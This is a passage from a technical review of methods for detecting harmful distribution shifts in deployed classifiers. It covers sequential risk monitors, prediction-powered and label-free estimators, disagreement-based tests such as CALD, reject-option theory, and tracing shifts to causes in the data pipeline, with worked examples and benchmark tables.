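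That is fewer than the 600 for a single Hoeffding test, because Hoeffding's inequality allows for losses that vary more than these errors do. An exact binomial test run once would need only about 150 outcomes for an even chance of an alarm, so checking continuously still takes about twice as many. The multipliers in the example suit a new error rate of 20%. At 16% the same account would tend to shrink, so in practice the monitor has to adjust the bets based on past outcomes.

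The betting method assumes that the error rate stays constant after the shift. For a rate that drifts, Podkopaev and Ramdas use a different confidence sequence, with a margin that depends on how much the losses have varied so far. They then monitor the running risk, which is the average of the expected losses from the first input to the latest. The running risk reacts slowly. If a model runs at 10% error for 1,000 inputs and then jumps to 20%, the running risk reaches 15% only after another 1,000 inputs. After 10,000 inputs at 10% error, it takes another 10,000. Starting a new test at every time point shortens the delay, but some test will eventually raise a false alarm, and the owner can control only the average time until that happens.

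### Stretching a few labels

Labels are often expensive, while unlabelled inputs cost almost nothing. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* adds unlabelled inputs to the monitor. A second model, which may be a larger one or even the deployed model itself, supplies synthetic labels, and a small number of true labels corrects for its mistakes. For $n$ labelled and $N$ unlabelled inputs from the same period, the estimated risk is

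$$\hat R = \frac{\eta}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \ell(f(\tilde x_j), \tilde y_j) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(f(x_i), y_i) - \eta\,\ell(f(x_i), \tilde y_i)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the loss, $y$ a true label, $\tilde y$ a synthetic one, and $\eta$ a weight for the synthetic labels. The first part estimates the loss from the synthetic labels, and the second part corrects that estimate.

Suppose an owner has 1,500 unlabelled and 100 labelled inputs. According to synthetic labels, the model errs on 14% of the unlabelled inputs and 15% of the labelled ones, but the true labels show 20 errors among the 100. With $\eta = 1$, the estimated error rate is 14 + 20 − 15 = 19%. The 100 true labels alone would give a standard error of 4.0 points. If the synthetic labels are wrong about whether the model erred on 11 of those 100 inputs, the combined estimate has a standard error of 3.4 points. The method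 also adjusts $\eta$, using data from earlier periods, to minimize the variance. Here the best $\eta$ is about 0.66, which lowers the standard error to 3.2 points, about what 160 true labels would give alone.

If the labelled inputs are a random sample of the current ones, the expected value of the estimate equals the true risk however bad the synthetic labels are, so the limit on false alarms remains valid. A hospital that learns the true diagnosis only for patients who return would not have such a sample, because those patients may be the ones the model got wrong.

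In the experiments, each time step supplied one labelled and 15 unlabelled inputs, and the monitors had a generous 25% allowance for false alarms. On images with slowly increasing noise, the running risk passed the limit at step 600. The combined monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, and a monitor using only the true labels did so at about step 800. A monitor by Schirmer and colleagues that uses no labels did not raise the alarm during the run. In a test that used a squared loss on the model's probabilities, synthetic labels from the deployed model, without a second model, brought the alarm forward from about step 790 to 760.

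The second experiment monitored a small language model that answers exam-style questions. The questions became harder from step 200, and the running risk passed the limit at step 280. The combined monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, compared with 530 using true labels alone. With the adjusted weight, replacing the three-billion-parameter model that supplied the synthetic labels with GPT-4.1, a better labeller, cut the average alarm time from 509 steps to 450. Synthetic labels therefore shorten the delay between crossing the limit and the alarm, but most of it remains.

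### Predicting the errors

For credit scoring and many diagnoses, the correct label may not arrive for months. Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, keep the sequential test but replace the missing errors with predicted ones. Their method needs labels only before deployment:

1. Train a second model, the error estimator, to predict the deployed model's error on each input.
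2. On further labelled data, choose a level $q$ above which a true error counts as high, and a threshold for the estimator's output above which an input counts as flagged. Among the pairs that keep the share of flagged inputs with low true error under a maximum, such as 20%, take the pair that flags the largest share of high-error inputs.
3. After deployment, track the share of inputs flagged. Subtract the share that the estimator flagged wrongly in step 2, and a margin for uncertainty. The result is the lower bound on the share of high-error inputs.
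4. Raise the alarm when this lower bound exceeds an upper bound on the old share of high-error inputs plus the tolerance.

The estimator doesn't have to predict errors precisely, because the method only uses whether an input's predicted error is above or below the threshold. Amoukou and colleagues also argue that predicting errors can be easier than the original task. If a model does well in general but badly on certain groups, the estimator only has to recognise those groups.

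They tested steps 1 and 2 on tables of house prices, bicycle hire, credit applications and health records. They removed part of the training data, for example 80% of the rows with above-median values of one feature, trained a random forest on the rest, and then gradually added the missing rows back to simulate a shift. The error estimators were poor, explaining less than 30% of the variation in the errors. Even so, the share of flagged inputs that were wrongly flagged almost always stayed below 25% after the shift, although it occasionally reached 40%. The estimators flagged between 40% and 90% of the high-error inputs.

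The alarm is less sensitive than the owner intended because the estimator misses some high-error inputs. Suppose that among 1,000 labelled inputs, 100 have high error, and the estimator flags 65 of these and 15 others. If the tolerance is five points, the alarm requires a lower bound on the high-error share above 15%, ignoring the margins. If the estimator continues to catch 65% of high-error inputs and its wrong flags stay at 1.5% of all inputs, the true high-error share has to reach 23% before the alarm goes off, so the actual tolerance is 13 points.

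The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that the share of inputs flagged despite low error does not rise after deployment. Amoukou and colleagues say that a large violation would require a shift aimed at these rare inputs, and that they found only small violations in realistic settings. But a new scanner could also cause a large one. If the estimator has learned that the classifier often misreads dark X-rays, and the scanner darkens every image without affecting the classifier's accuracy, the share of flagged images will jump and the alarm will sound for a harmless shift. Reintroducing rows that the model never trained on is a mild test of the assumption, because the model tends to make larger errors on unfamiliar rows.

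### Making a model disagree with itself

Another family of methods measures how easily a model can change its answers on a new batch. Detectron, from Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2023), trains a small ensemble of classifiers to agree with the original on familiar data but disagree with it as often as possible on the new batch. If the new batch resembles the familiar data, these goals conflict and the classifiers can disagree only a little. Frequent disagreement therefore suggests that the batch has shifted.

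The earlier cat-and-dog example shows both the appeal and the weakness of this approach. A retrained copy can tilt the boundary between the two classes so that it labels everything near the fox, at (4, −3), as a dog. This raises its error on the training animals only from about 2% to 5%, whereas disagreeing about ordinary cats would mean mislabelling the training cats as well. But tilting the boundary the other way changes the label of the pencil drawing at (4, 3) with the same small increase in error, even though the original label was correct. High disagreement therefore shows that the training data don't settle which label is right, but not that the original label is wrong.

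*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (Nguyen, Shui and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea into D3M, a three-stage Bayesian test that is calibrated to harm and has stated guarantees on its false alarm and detection rates. Like Detectron, D3M starts from a fully trained classifier and perturbs its weights.

This is impractical for a newer kind of model. A prior-fitted network, or PFN, trains in advance on millions of synthetic tables. To classify the rows of a new table, it reads some labelled rows from that table and predicts the rest in a single pass, without further training. A second copy for each table would have to go through that expensive pre-training too. Nguyen and colleagues therefore adjust only the decoder, the last part of the PFN, for a short time. Their method, CALD, works as follows:

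1. Set aside 128 familiar rows with known labels as an anchor set.
2. Take a batch of 128 other familiar rows and record the label $\hat y$ that the PFN gives each one.
3. Train the decoder for 50 steps to be right on the anchor set and to abandon its own labels on the batch.
4. Record $\lambda$, the loss on the anchor set after this training, and restore the decoder.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with 50 familiar batches.
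6. Do the same with the new batch, and raise the alarm if its $\lambda$ is lower than about 95% of the 50 recorded values.

The training in step 3 minimises the sum of two losses. The first is the ordinary cross-entropy on the anchor set. The second, which comes from Detectron, is the average over the batch of

$$-\frac{1}{C-1}\sum_{c \ne \hat y} \log p_c$$

where $C$ is the number of classes and $p_c$ the probability that the PFN gives class $c$. It falls as the probability moves from the original label to the others.

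A low loss triggers the alarm because it suggests that the batch differs from the anchor set. If the two are similar, pushing the decoder away from its labels on the batch also pushes it away from correct labels on the anchor set, so the loss $\lambda$ stays high. If they differ, the decoder can change its answers on the batch and still improve on the anchor set, so $\lambda$ can fall.

For a batch without any shift, the probability of a false alarm is at most $\alpha + 1/(K+1)$, where $\alpha$ is the chosen level and $K$ is the number of familiar batches. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $K = 50$, the bound is 7%. This guarantee is much narrower than that of Podkopaev and Ramdas because it doesn't cover batches with a benign shift, which a harm detector should ignore. It also covers only one batch at a time, so an owner who tests a new batch every day at a 5% false alarm rate should expect one or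 two false alarms a month even if nothing changes.

### CALD on harmful and benign shifts

Nguyen and colleagues tested CALD with two PFNs, TabPFN and TabICL, on 14 datasets. Seven are ordinary tables, and seven contain images or text that another network has converted into rows of numbers. They call a shift harmful if accuracy falls by more than 4.8 points, roughly the smallest fall distinguishable from chance with 1,280 test samples. The table gives the percentage of shifted batches that set off each alarm, with thresholds chosen to flag 5% of familiar batches. A good detector has low numbers in the first seven rows and high numbers in the rest.

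| Dataset | What changes | Fall in accuracy (points) | CALD, TabPFN | CALD, TabICL | Nearest neighbour | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult Income | Men to women | −9.4 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Diabetes Readmission | Emergency to planned admissions | −2.3 | 92 | 100 | 100 | 36 |
| Amazon Reviews | New reviewers | 1.5 | 8 | 13 | 22 | 22 |
| Credit Default | University to graduate-school clients | 2.8 | 100 | 24 | 100 | 45 |
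| Folktables (US income) | Another state | 3.1 | 2 | 58 | 77 | 47 |
| Bank Marketing | Before to after the 2008 crash | 4.4 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| CelebA (faces) | Pairing of hair colour and gender | 4.5 | 73 | 3 | 100 | 37 |
| CivilComments | Comments that mention an identity group | 7.4 | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Camelyon17 (tissue) | Another hospital | 8.9 | 19 | 100 | 95 | 97 |
| Waterbirds | Birds against unusual backgrounds | 11.6 | 46 | 99 | 97 | 100 |
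| CIFAR-10 | Newly collected test images | 12.4 | 100 | 99 | 10 | 96 |
| UCI Heart Disease | Cleveland to Hungarian patients | 15.6 | 71 | 71 | 99 | 74 |
| PACS | Photographs to artworks | 27.9 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Covertype (forests) | Higher elevations | 83.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

The nearest-neighbour score raises an alarm on an average of 86% of batches under harmful shifts and 86% under benign ones, so it carries almost no information about harm. CALD does better on TabICL, where it raises an alarm on 95% of batches under harmful shifts and 43% under benign ones. It does less well on TabPFN, at 77% and 53%, and misses most batches from the new hospital. MSP, which uses the classifier's own confidence, averages 95% and 55%, so it is a stronger competitor to CALD than the nearest-neighbour score. Nguyen and colleagues are right that, at least on TabICL, CALD balances the two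 rates better than the 15 simpler methods they compared it with, but its advantage over MSP is modest.

The table also depends on the accuracy loss chosen as the threshold for harm. The bank model lost 4.4 points of accuracy after the 2008 crash, so an owner who tolerates a loss of at most four points would count CALD's alarms there as correct.

Nguyen and colleagues examine four benign datasets that set off CALD on at least one of the PFNs: Diabetes Readmission, Bank Marketing, Credit Default and Folktables. These shifts are easy to detect. The nearest-neighbour score, the Mahalanobis score and maximum mean discrepancy, a standard test for whether two samples differ, all separate shifted from familiar batches with AUROCs above 90% on all four datasets. Nguyen and colleagues also report that MSP and an energy-based score reach 90%, but their figures show this only for some of the datasets.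 The diabetes model is slightly more accurate after the shift. A novelty detector would be right to flag these batches, since they do differ from the familiar ones.

The reason lies in what accuracy depends on. Let $p_0$ and $p_1$ be the old and new distributions, $r$ the ratio $p_1/p_0$ for an input and its label, and $e$ equal to 1 if the model gets that input wrong and 0 if not. Provided that $p_0$ is above zero wherever $p_1$ is, the rise in the error rate is

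$$R_T - R_S = \mathbb{E}_{p_0}\big[(r-1)\,e\big]$$

Inputs that the model gets right have $e = 0$, so the error rate changes only when the inputs it gets wrong become more or less common. Suppose a model labels two kinds of patient correctly, making up 50% and 40% of the total, and a third kind, making up 10%, wrongly. If the shares change to 20%, 70% and 10%, 30% of the total has shifted from one kind to another, but the error rate is still 10%. If they change to 45%, 35% and 20%, only 10% has shifted, but the error rate has doubled. CALD responds to shifts among all three kinds, so it can raise an alarm for the first change and has a smaller shift to detect in the second.

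In a simulated two-feature problem where harm and novelty could be varied separately, CALD's detection rate rose with the loss of accuracy. It raised no alarm for a small harmless displacement of the inputs, but it did for larger ones. The paper proposes raising an alarm only if the PFN's average confidence has also dropped by a set amount. This condition can only remove alarms, but it makes the alarm depend on the PFN's confidence being accurate on the shifted data.

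The theory behind CALD is also limited to extreme cases. A theorem shows that $\lambda$ is lower on average for shifted batches than for familiar ones, provided that the PFN represents the shifted rows in directions nearly at right angles to the anchor rows. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that this guarantees detection only for shifts very far from the training data. They estimated the condition on ten datasets, and it held on none. They then tested the mechanism the proof relies on, and found that the two training goals conflict less on shifted batches in nine of the ten datasets. This supports the explanation for moderate shifts on those datasets but doesn't guarantee that it holds on others.

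CALD also does not cover changes in the rule linking inputs to labels. If a new treatment changes which patients return to hospital but their records look the same, no method that uses only the records can detect the change. Podkopaev and Ramdas's monitor would detect it once the outcomes arrived.

### Late alarms and hidden groups

An alarm about overall performance comes after the model has made the mistakes that reveal the problem. In the 600-outcome example, the model makes about 120 errors on the labelled cases, twice as many as at its old error rate. If the hospital learns the outcome for only one patient in five, the model will have assessed 3,000 patients and mislabelled about 600 by the time of the alarm. It assesses more patients while the hospital waits for diagnoses. In the language-model experiment, the harder questions began 300 steps before the combined monitor's alarm. At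 16 questions per step, the model had received about 4,800 of them by then.

Supporters can reply that the decision to withdraw a model should rest on evidence about its average performance, and that a separate input-level detector can protect individual patients while that evidence accumulates. This is reasonable, but it means that a safety-critical system can't rely on the overall alarm alone. Label-free methods shorten the wait, but they depend on the assumptions described above.

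The average can also hide serious harm to a small group. Suppose 500 of a hospital's 10,000 patients come from one clinic, and the model's error rate for them rises from 10% to 60% after the clinic replaces its scanner. If the rate for the other patients stays at 10%, the overall rate rises only to 12.5%, within a tolerance of five percentage points. If the rate for the other patients falls to 7% in the same period, the overall rate improves to about 9.7%, even though the model is wrong for most of the clinic's patients.

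The datasets in the CALD tests contain milder versions of this. On online comments, TabPFN's accuracy in judging toxicity was 91.8% for comments that mention no identity group and 84.4% for those that do. If comments that mention an identity group made up a tenth of the total, overall accuracy would be 91.1%, a drop of less than one point. The full 7.4-point drop appears in the tests because each shifted batch contains only comments that mention an identity group.

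An owner can choose a loss that counts errors on a vulnerable group more heavily, or run a separate monitor for each group. Separate monitors need many more labels. With ten groups and the 5% allowance divided among them, the single Hoeffding test from the earlier example needs about 1,060 outcomes per group instead of 600. If a group makes up 5% of patients, collecting that many takes about 21,000 outcomes across all patients. The owner must also list the groups in advance, and the hospital may not think of "patients from the clinic with the new scanner" as a group until someone notices the errors.

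## The case for separate alarms and thresholds for each kind of shift

An ambiguous X-ray needs a second reading, one that shows a disease outside the model's labels needs a specialist, and one from a failing sensor needs an engineer. With a single score and threshold, all three go to the same queue. A separate monitor for each clinic would show a hospital where its model fails, but not which of these responses is needed.

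Supporters of separate alarms say that this loses information. They can point to a proof that the best rule for the simple choice between answering and deferring to a person uses two measurements. The evidence is more mixed for their claim that an alarm can also identify the cause.

### What an answer costs

Chow's rule assumes that every input belongs to a known class. Franc, Prusa and Paplham (2023), in *Reject option models comprising out-of-distribution detection*, extend it to a stream in which a share $\pi$ of the inputs comes from another source and has no correct label on the classifier's list. The owner sets a cost $\varepsilon_1$ for deferring a known input, $\varepsilon_2$ for answering a new-class input and $\varepsilon_3$ for deferring one. The best system gives the same labels as before and defers when

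$$r(x) + (\varepsilon_2 - \varepsilon_3)\,\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}\,\frac{p_{out}(x)}{p_{in}(x)} > \varepsilon_1$$

Here $r(x)$ is the conditional risk, calculated as if the input belonged to a known class. The density ratio is the one Zhang and Wischik recommended for detecting unfamiliar inputs. Multiplying it by $\pi/(1-\pi)$ gives the odds $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability that this input belongs to a new class.

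Suppose a wrong answer on a known class costs 1, deferring a known-class input costs 0.2, answering a new-class input costs 5, and deferring a new-class input costs nothing. If $e$ is the probability of an error given a known class, answering costs $(1-p)e + 5p$ on average and deferring costs $0.2(1-p)$. The system should therefore defer when

$$\frac{5p}{1-p} + e > 0.2$$

| Input | $p$ | $e$ | $5p/(1-p)$ | Sum | Decision |
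|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.005 | 0.35 | 0.025 | 0.375 | Defer, because it is ambiguous |
| B | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.435 | 0.485 | Defer, because it may be new |
| C | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.051 | 0.101 | Answer |

Input B is 92% likely to belong to a known class, and if it does, the classifier has a 95% chance of being right. B still goes to a person because an error in the remaining 8% of cases would be so harmful. No threshold on $e$ alone can separate B from C, since $e$ is 0.05 for both. A threshold on $p$ alone also fails. A has a lower $p$ than C, so any threshold that defers A also defers C.

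A perfect failure detector of the kind Averly and Chao describe would do better, because it counts every new-class input as an error. The total chance of a wrong label is 35% for A, 13% for B and 6% for C, so a threshold of 10% gives the right decision for all three. But this detector treats all wrong labels as equally bad. An input with $p = 0$ and $e = 0.17$ is more likely than B to receive a wrong label, yet the system should answer it, because 0.17 is below 0.2.

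The argument for two measurements therefore depends on the penalties assigned to different errors. If answering a new-class input carried a penalty of 1, like any other error, and every deferral a penalty of 0.2, the formula would reduce to deferring whenever the total chance of a wrong label exceeds 20%, which is failure detection with Chow's threshold. By this reasoning, an owner for whom mislabelling an unknown disease is no worse than confusing two known ones does not need two measurements.

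The costs don't have to be exact. B goes to a person as long as the cost of answering a new-class input is above about 1.7, and C receives an answer until that cost exceeds about 15. The share of new-class inputs can also change a decision. If the table describes a stream with 5% new-class inputs and the share rises to 15%, the probability for an image like C rises from 1% to 3.3%. Its sum becomes 0.22, so the system should now defer the image even though the image itself is the same.

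Franc and colleagues acknowledge that owners often can't express all these costs in the same units, so they offer two alternatives that use targets instead. In the first, the owner requires the system to accept at least a certain share of known inputs and at most a certain share of new ones, and then minimizes errors on the accepted known inputs. In the second, the owner limits the share of new-class inputs among everything the system accepts, which requires knowing $\pi$. Both have a solution of the same form, in which the system multiplies the density ratio by a constant $\mu$, adds the conditional risk, and compares the sum with a threshold. Only $\mu$ and the threshold change.

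Changes of style fit this theory poorly. The model draws each input either from the training distribution or from a source of inputs with no correct label, and a drawing of a known animal comes from neither. The rule still holds if $e$ means the chance of error on a known class in the input's style. In the earlier example of 10,000 images, the classifier mislabelled 300 of 1,500 images in a new style, or 20%. A drawing with the same $p$ as C would then have a sum of 0.25, and the system should defer it. But a detector of new classes can't provide that 20% error rate.

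### One number or two

An artificial problem from Franc and colleagues shows the limits of using either measurement alone. Three known classes lie along a line, centred on −1, 1 and 3. A quarter of all inputs are new and cluster tightly around 3, where the classifier is fairly confident. The system must accept at least 70% of known inputs and at most 20% of new ones. With conditional risk alone, no threshold meets both targets. With the density ratio alone, the system meets them with an error rate of 15.7% on accepted known inputs. Combining the two measurements with the best weighting lowers the error rate to 13.3%. The AUROC for separating new inputs from known ones is 88% for both the density ratio alone and the combination, so comparing them by AUROC would miss the improvement.

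The true densities were available here, but for real images Franc and colleagues replaced the conditional risk with MSP and the density ratio with a detector of unfamiliar inputs, such as the nearest-neighbour score. With CIFAR-10 as the known classes, CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar images and 80% of known images accepted, the error rate on accepted known images was 0.676% with MSP, 0.665% with the nearest-neighbour score and 0.652% with both. The combination therefore made about one fewer error per 8,000 accepted images than the better single score. Its AUROC for unfamiliar images was 89.6%, the same as the nearest-neighbour score's and above MSP's 87.1%, so it did at least as well as either score on both measures. However, the procedure picks the weight and threshold on the same images it uses for evaluation, which favours the combination because it has more settings to adjust.

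The theorem adds two measurements, and a single threshold on the sum is enough to decide whether to answer, so the theorem doesn't require two alarms. Separate alarms become useful once the owner has more than one way to defer.

Suppose an ordinary reviewer costs 0.2 for an input from a known class but misses new classes, and each miss costs 5 as before. A specialist costs 0.4 for any input and recognises new classes. Sending B to the reviewer costs $0.92 \times 0.2 + 0.08 \times 5 = 0.58$ on average, so the specialist is the better choice. An input D with $p = 0.001$ and $e = 0.48$ has the same sum as B, 0.485, but sending it to the reviewer costs only 0.205 on average, so the reviewer is the better choice. A system that stored only the sum couldn't distinguish B from D.

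However, an owner with good estimates should decide whether to answer by using the sum of the two parts, rather than a separate threshold for each. Li and colleagues give each of their two scores its own threshold. In the example, that could mean deferring if either $5p/(1-p)$ or $e$ exceeds 0.2. An input with 0.15 on each passes both tests, although its sum of 0.30 means that the expected loss from answering is about 0.1 higher than from deferring. Lowering both thresholds to 0.1 would catch it, but would also defer an input with $e = 0.15$ and no chance of being new, which the system should answer. The owner should use the separate parts to decide who looks at a deferred input.

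### Two thresholds on real images

Li and colleagues measured how much a second threshold improves a system that receives known and unfamiliar images. They extended two common measures, including F1, which is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum. Precision is the share of accepted images that the classifier labels correctly, and recall is the share of all known images that the system accepts and labels correctly. If a system receives 1,000 known and 1,000 unfamiliar images and accepts 900, of which 700 are known images with correct labels, its precision is 77.8%, its recall is 70%, and its F1 is 73.7%. The two-threshold version, DS-F1, is the highest F1 over all pairs of thresholds.

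DS-AURC extends the AURC in a similar way. Many pairs of thresholds can accept the same share of known images, so DS-AURC uses the pair with the lowest risk at each level of coverage. Every accepted unfamiliar image counts as an error. The table gives the resulting average risks in percent, where lower is better. "Near" images come from classes that resemble the known ones, and "far" images look very different.

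| System | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 20.3 | 36.8 | 24.1 | 9.8 |
| SIRC, one combined score | 19.9 | 35.5 | 24.5 | 10.3 |
| Plug-in rule, one combined score | 19.9 | 35.7 | 24.5 | 10.3 |
| MSP and nearest neighbour, two thresholds | 19.7 | 33.5 | 22.9 | 7.9 |
| MSP and Mahalanobis, two thresholds | 20.2 | 35.5 | 22.6 | 7.7 |

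SIRC, a method by Xia and Bouganis, combines the classifier's confidence and a second score into one number. The version in the table uses MSP and a measure computed from the network's features. The plug-in rule, from Narasimhan and colleagues, starts with a formula that accounts for both errors on known classes and unfamiliar inputs, and replaces the formula's unknown quantities with estimates. Both methods do slightly better than MSP on CIFAR-100 and slightly worse on ImageNet.

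The two-threshold systems do better, especially on far images, but the comparison favours them. DS-AURC uses the best pair of thresholds at every coverage, chosen with the test labels, so it can't be worse than the result for either score alone. SIRC and the plug-in rule fix how they combine the scores before the test, and the owner of a deployed two-threshold system would also have to fix its thresholds in advance.

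Li and colleagues tested this case. They chose thresholds for a CIFAR-100 classifier using CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar images, then applied them to a stream whose unfamiliar images were handwritten digits. They compared the results with those from the best thresholds for the digits. To detect unfamiliar images, they used ReAct, which limits unusually large values inside the network before computing a score. The figures are F1 in percent.

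| System | Thresholds chosen with CIFAR-10 | Best thresholds for the digits |
|---|---|---|
| MSP alone | 24.4 | 27.2 |
| ReAct alone | 24.9 | 30.3 |
| Both | 26.0 | 31.9 |

The second score helps in both columns, as Li and colleagues say, but the thresholds matter more than the number of scores. Two scores with thresholds chosen for the wrong unfamiliar images do worse than either score with the right threshold. In the two-score system, the MSP threshold was 0.927 when CIFAR-10 was used as the unfamiliar images, but the best value for the digits was 0.371. An owner who expects the wrong kind of new object can set a threshold that far off without seeing any problem in the validation results. Li and colleagues describe threshold selection as underexplored and suggest that synthetic images might help.

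Better training can also lower risk more than a second threshold does. The SURE+ training recipe combines several ways of altering the training images with methods that make the final weights more stable. On the near images for CIFAR-100, it lowered the average risk with MSP alone from 20.2% to 17.3%, and adding the best second score lowered it only to 16.9%. On ImageNet, however, adding ReAct as a second score to a large pre-trained network with ordinary fine-tuning lowered the risk from 16.8% with MSP alone to 14.6%. A second threshold is therefore sometimes worth having for similar-looking new classes, and the gain depends on what the network's features already contain.

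### An alarm for the camera

Neither threshold in these experiments identifies a faulty sensor. CovariateFlow, the density model by Viviers and colleagues, targets this problem. Its average AUROC was 74.9% for separating ordinary CIFAR-10 images from 19 kinds of degraded copies, and 72.3% on a 200-class version of ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the AUROC rose from 65.9% at the mildest level of degradation to 81.7% at the strongest. At a true positive rate of 95%, the false positive rate was about 60% on both datasets, far too high for an alarm about individual images.

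A faulty sensor usually affects every image it takes, though, so the alarm can use the average score over many images. Suppose the scores of normal and degraded images follow two normal distributions with the same spread, and their AUROC is 75%. Averaging the scores over 25 images from the same camera would raise the AUROC above 99.9%. A detector too weak to reject individual X-rays could therefore still be accurate enough to decide when to call an engineer, provided that the fault persists and changes the average score.

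The way the CovariateFlow score is built also supports keeping measurements separate. It takes the log density of an image and the steepness of that density around it, measures how many standard deviations each is from its training average, and adds the two distances. The density alone reacts strongly to noise but is quite normal for blurred images, and its AUROC on the ImageNet test was 25.5%, far below guessing. The steepness alone misses noise but reacts to blur and colour changes. The sum reacts to both noise and blur, but it hides the separate distances, which would give an engineer a hint about whether to look for a noisy sensor or an out-of-focus lens.

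An alarm designed for covariate shift can also react to new classes. Viviers and colleagues report that CovariateFlow effectively separates CIFAR-10, which contains animals and vehicles, from photographs of house numbers. The two datasets differ in content as well as image statistics. A camera alarm based on such a detector would go off when the camera is fine but the objects are new.

A more recent detector achieves much better results with more information. Gabetni, Rocchi and colleagues (2026), in *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo-Labeling for Robust Positive-Unlabeled Learning*, start from normal images and a pool of unlabelled ones that mixes normal and shifted images. Their method, S-PUNA, works as follows:

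1. Compute features for all images from a middle layer of a pre-trained network, because later layers discard details of style.
2. Rank the pool by distance to the normal images. Provisionally mark the closest few as normal and the furthest few as shifted.
3. For each remaining image, compare its average distance to its nearest neighbours in the normal set with the same average for the shifted set. Add the clearest cases to each set, and repeat.
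4. Stop when the features of the shifted set begin to vary along fewer directions, which suggests that normal images are entering it.
5. Train a small classifier on the two sets to recognise shifted images.

On ImageNet, S-PUNA reached an AUROC of 97.9% for subtle shifts (a newly collected test set and images of the same classes from generative models), with a false positive rate of 9.7% at a 95% true positive rate. Detectors that used only normal data did poorly on these shifts, and even detectors trained on labelled shifted images averaged 89.8%. S-PUNA's average over subtle and strong shifts fell from 98.2% when half the pool was shifted to 91.6% when 5% was.

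The method needs a mixed pool, which limits its use as a first warning. Step 2 marks the most distant images as shifted even if the pool contains no shift, so the owner needs another reason to believe that something has changed. The method would suit a hospital that knows it has a new scanner and wants to find which images in a mixed archive came from it. The benchmarks also keep the classes fixed, so they do not test whether the resulting classifier would avoid flagging a new disease photographed with the old equipment.

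### Customers or a broken table

"Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift" illustrates the difference between a population change and a pipeline fault with a music service that predicts which subscribers will leave. Suppose that in the old data, 100 of 1,000 subscribers showed no listening activity. Half of those left, compared with 10% of the others. This month, 550 of 1,000 show no activity.

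If 450 more people have really stopped listening and behave like the earlier inactive subscribers, about 320 of the 1,000 will leave. But a failed link between two tables could instead have replaced the activity of half the active users with zero. The column would look the same, but only 140 people would leave, as before, including just 95 of the 550 who appear inactive. The company should offer discounts in the first case and repair the software in the second.

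Leest and colleagues compared two standard ways of estimating a model's performance without new labels, each of which assumes a different cause of shift. Importance weighting gives more weight to old labelled rows that resemble the new ones, which is right if the population changed. Optimal transport pairs new rows with old ones and keeps the old outcomes, which is right if only the recording changed. With a simulated change in behaviour, importance weighting misestimated the model's F1 by 0.01 and optimal transport by 0.41. With a failed link, the errors were 0.16 and 0.05. When both happened together, the errors were 0.11 and 0.36, both larger than the 0.06 error from assuming that performance had not changed.

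Their own method uses records from the data pipeline, such as whether each link between tables succeeded, how old each copy of the data is, and which version of a conversion rule produced a value.

1. Compare these records between the old and the new period to find which steps have changed.
2. Reproduce the same faults in the old labelled data, for example by blanking the same share of a column.
3. Reweight the old rows to match the new population, using only columns that the faults didn't touch.
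4. Run the model on the altered rows and compare its predictions with the known outcomes, which estimates current performance.
5. Repeat with one fault removed. The difference estimates what repairing that fault would gain.

Accounting for both causes generally gave the best estimates. Across 12 datasets with missing values, the average error in estimated F1 was 4.8 points when Leest and colleagues assumed no change, 3.8 when they reproduced only the population change, 4.0 with only the faults, and 2.6 with both. However, the faults were simulated, and the main experiments assume that they are already known from the pipeline's records.

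Step 5 matters because an alarm that identifies a cause may still mislead engineers about its importance. In a simulated 12-week run of the music service, a link to the table of user profiles failed for a substantial share of subscribers in week 6, but repairing it would have gained little. A change in how the software coded payment methods did more damage. By week 12, replacing an outdated copy of the activity data would have slightly lowered the model's F1. Leest and colleagues note that engineers commonly use dashboards to watch the input columns and measures of data quality, which correspond only weakly to actual performance losses. Giving each column its own alarm would make this problem worse.

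The run also shows that naming causes from records can fail when the records are incomplete. In week 8 the model's performance fell sharply, and the method missed the drop. The share of subscribers who left had almost doubled from the week before, for reasons that weren't in the pipeline's records.

*Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) proposes extending the search to the whole system, using diagrams of what causes what. One view shows how data passes between the pipeline, the model and the application that uses its predictions, and identifies the team that should investigate. A more detailed view of each part helps that team find the faulty component. A view of the outside world shows whether a known external change could explain the shift.

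The search compares each quantity with its direct causes. Suppose users become less active. If they are also younger than before, but people of each age are as active as they used to be, the change in age explains the fall. If the mix of ages is the same, the cause lies elsewhere. The same reasoning applies to software, where a failed job changes the relation between a step's input and its output. If the search reaches the edge of the diagram without finding the cause, the proposed procedure returns "cannot determine", which is a sensible outcome for an alarm.

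The proposal has not yet been tested in experiments, and Leest and colleagues say that it assumes extensive records throughout the system. A bank or a large online service may have such records, but a clinic that bought its classifier from a vendor probably has access to little beyond the images and labels.

### The price of more alarms

Each new alarm adds false alarms. Suppose an owner runs separate detectors for ambiguity, new classes and sensor faults, each with a threshold that flags 5% of familiar images. A single detector flags 400 of the 8,000 familiar images in the earlier example. All three flag about 1,140, or 14%, if their errors are independent, and fewer if they tend to flag the same images.

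The owner can keep the total false alarm rate near 5% by allowing each detector only a third of that, but each will then miss more. For a score with an AUROC of 92% whose values follow two normal distributions with the same spread, cutting the false alarm rate from 5% to 1.67% lowers the detection rate from 64% to 45%. Whether this loss is worthwhile depends on how much the owner gains from knowing the cause. If the system's only response is to pass the image to the same radiologist, the gain is small, and one combined score makes better use of the 5%.

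The loss shrinks when the alarms work at different levels. An alarm about the scanner can use a day's worth of images and go off at most once a day, so it uses none of the 5% of individual images that the other alarms share. The alarms may also go to different people. One false alarm a month sent to an engineer adds nothing to the radiologist's queue.

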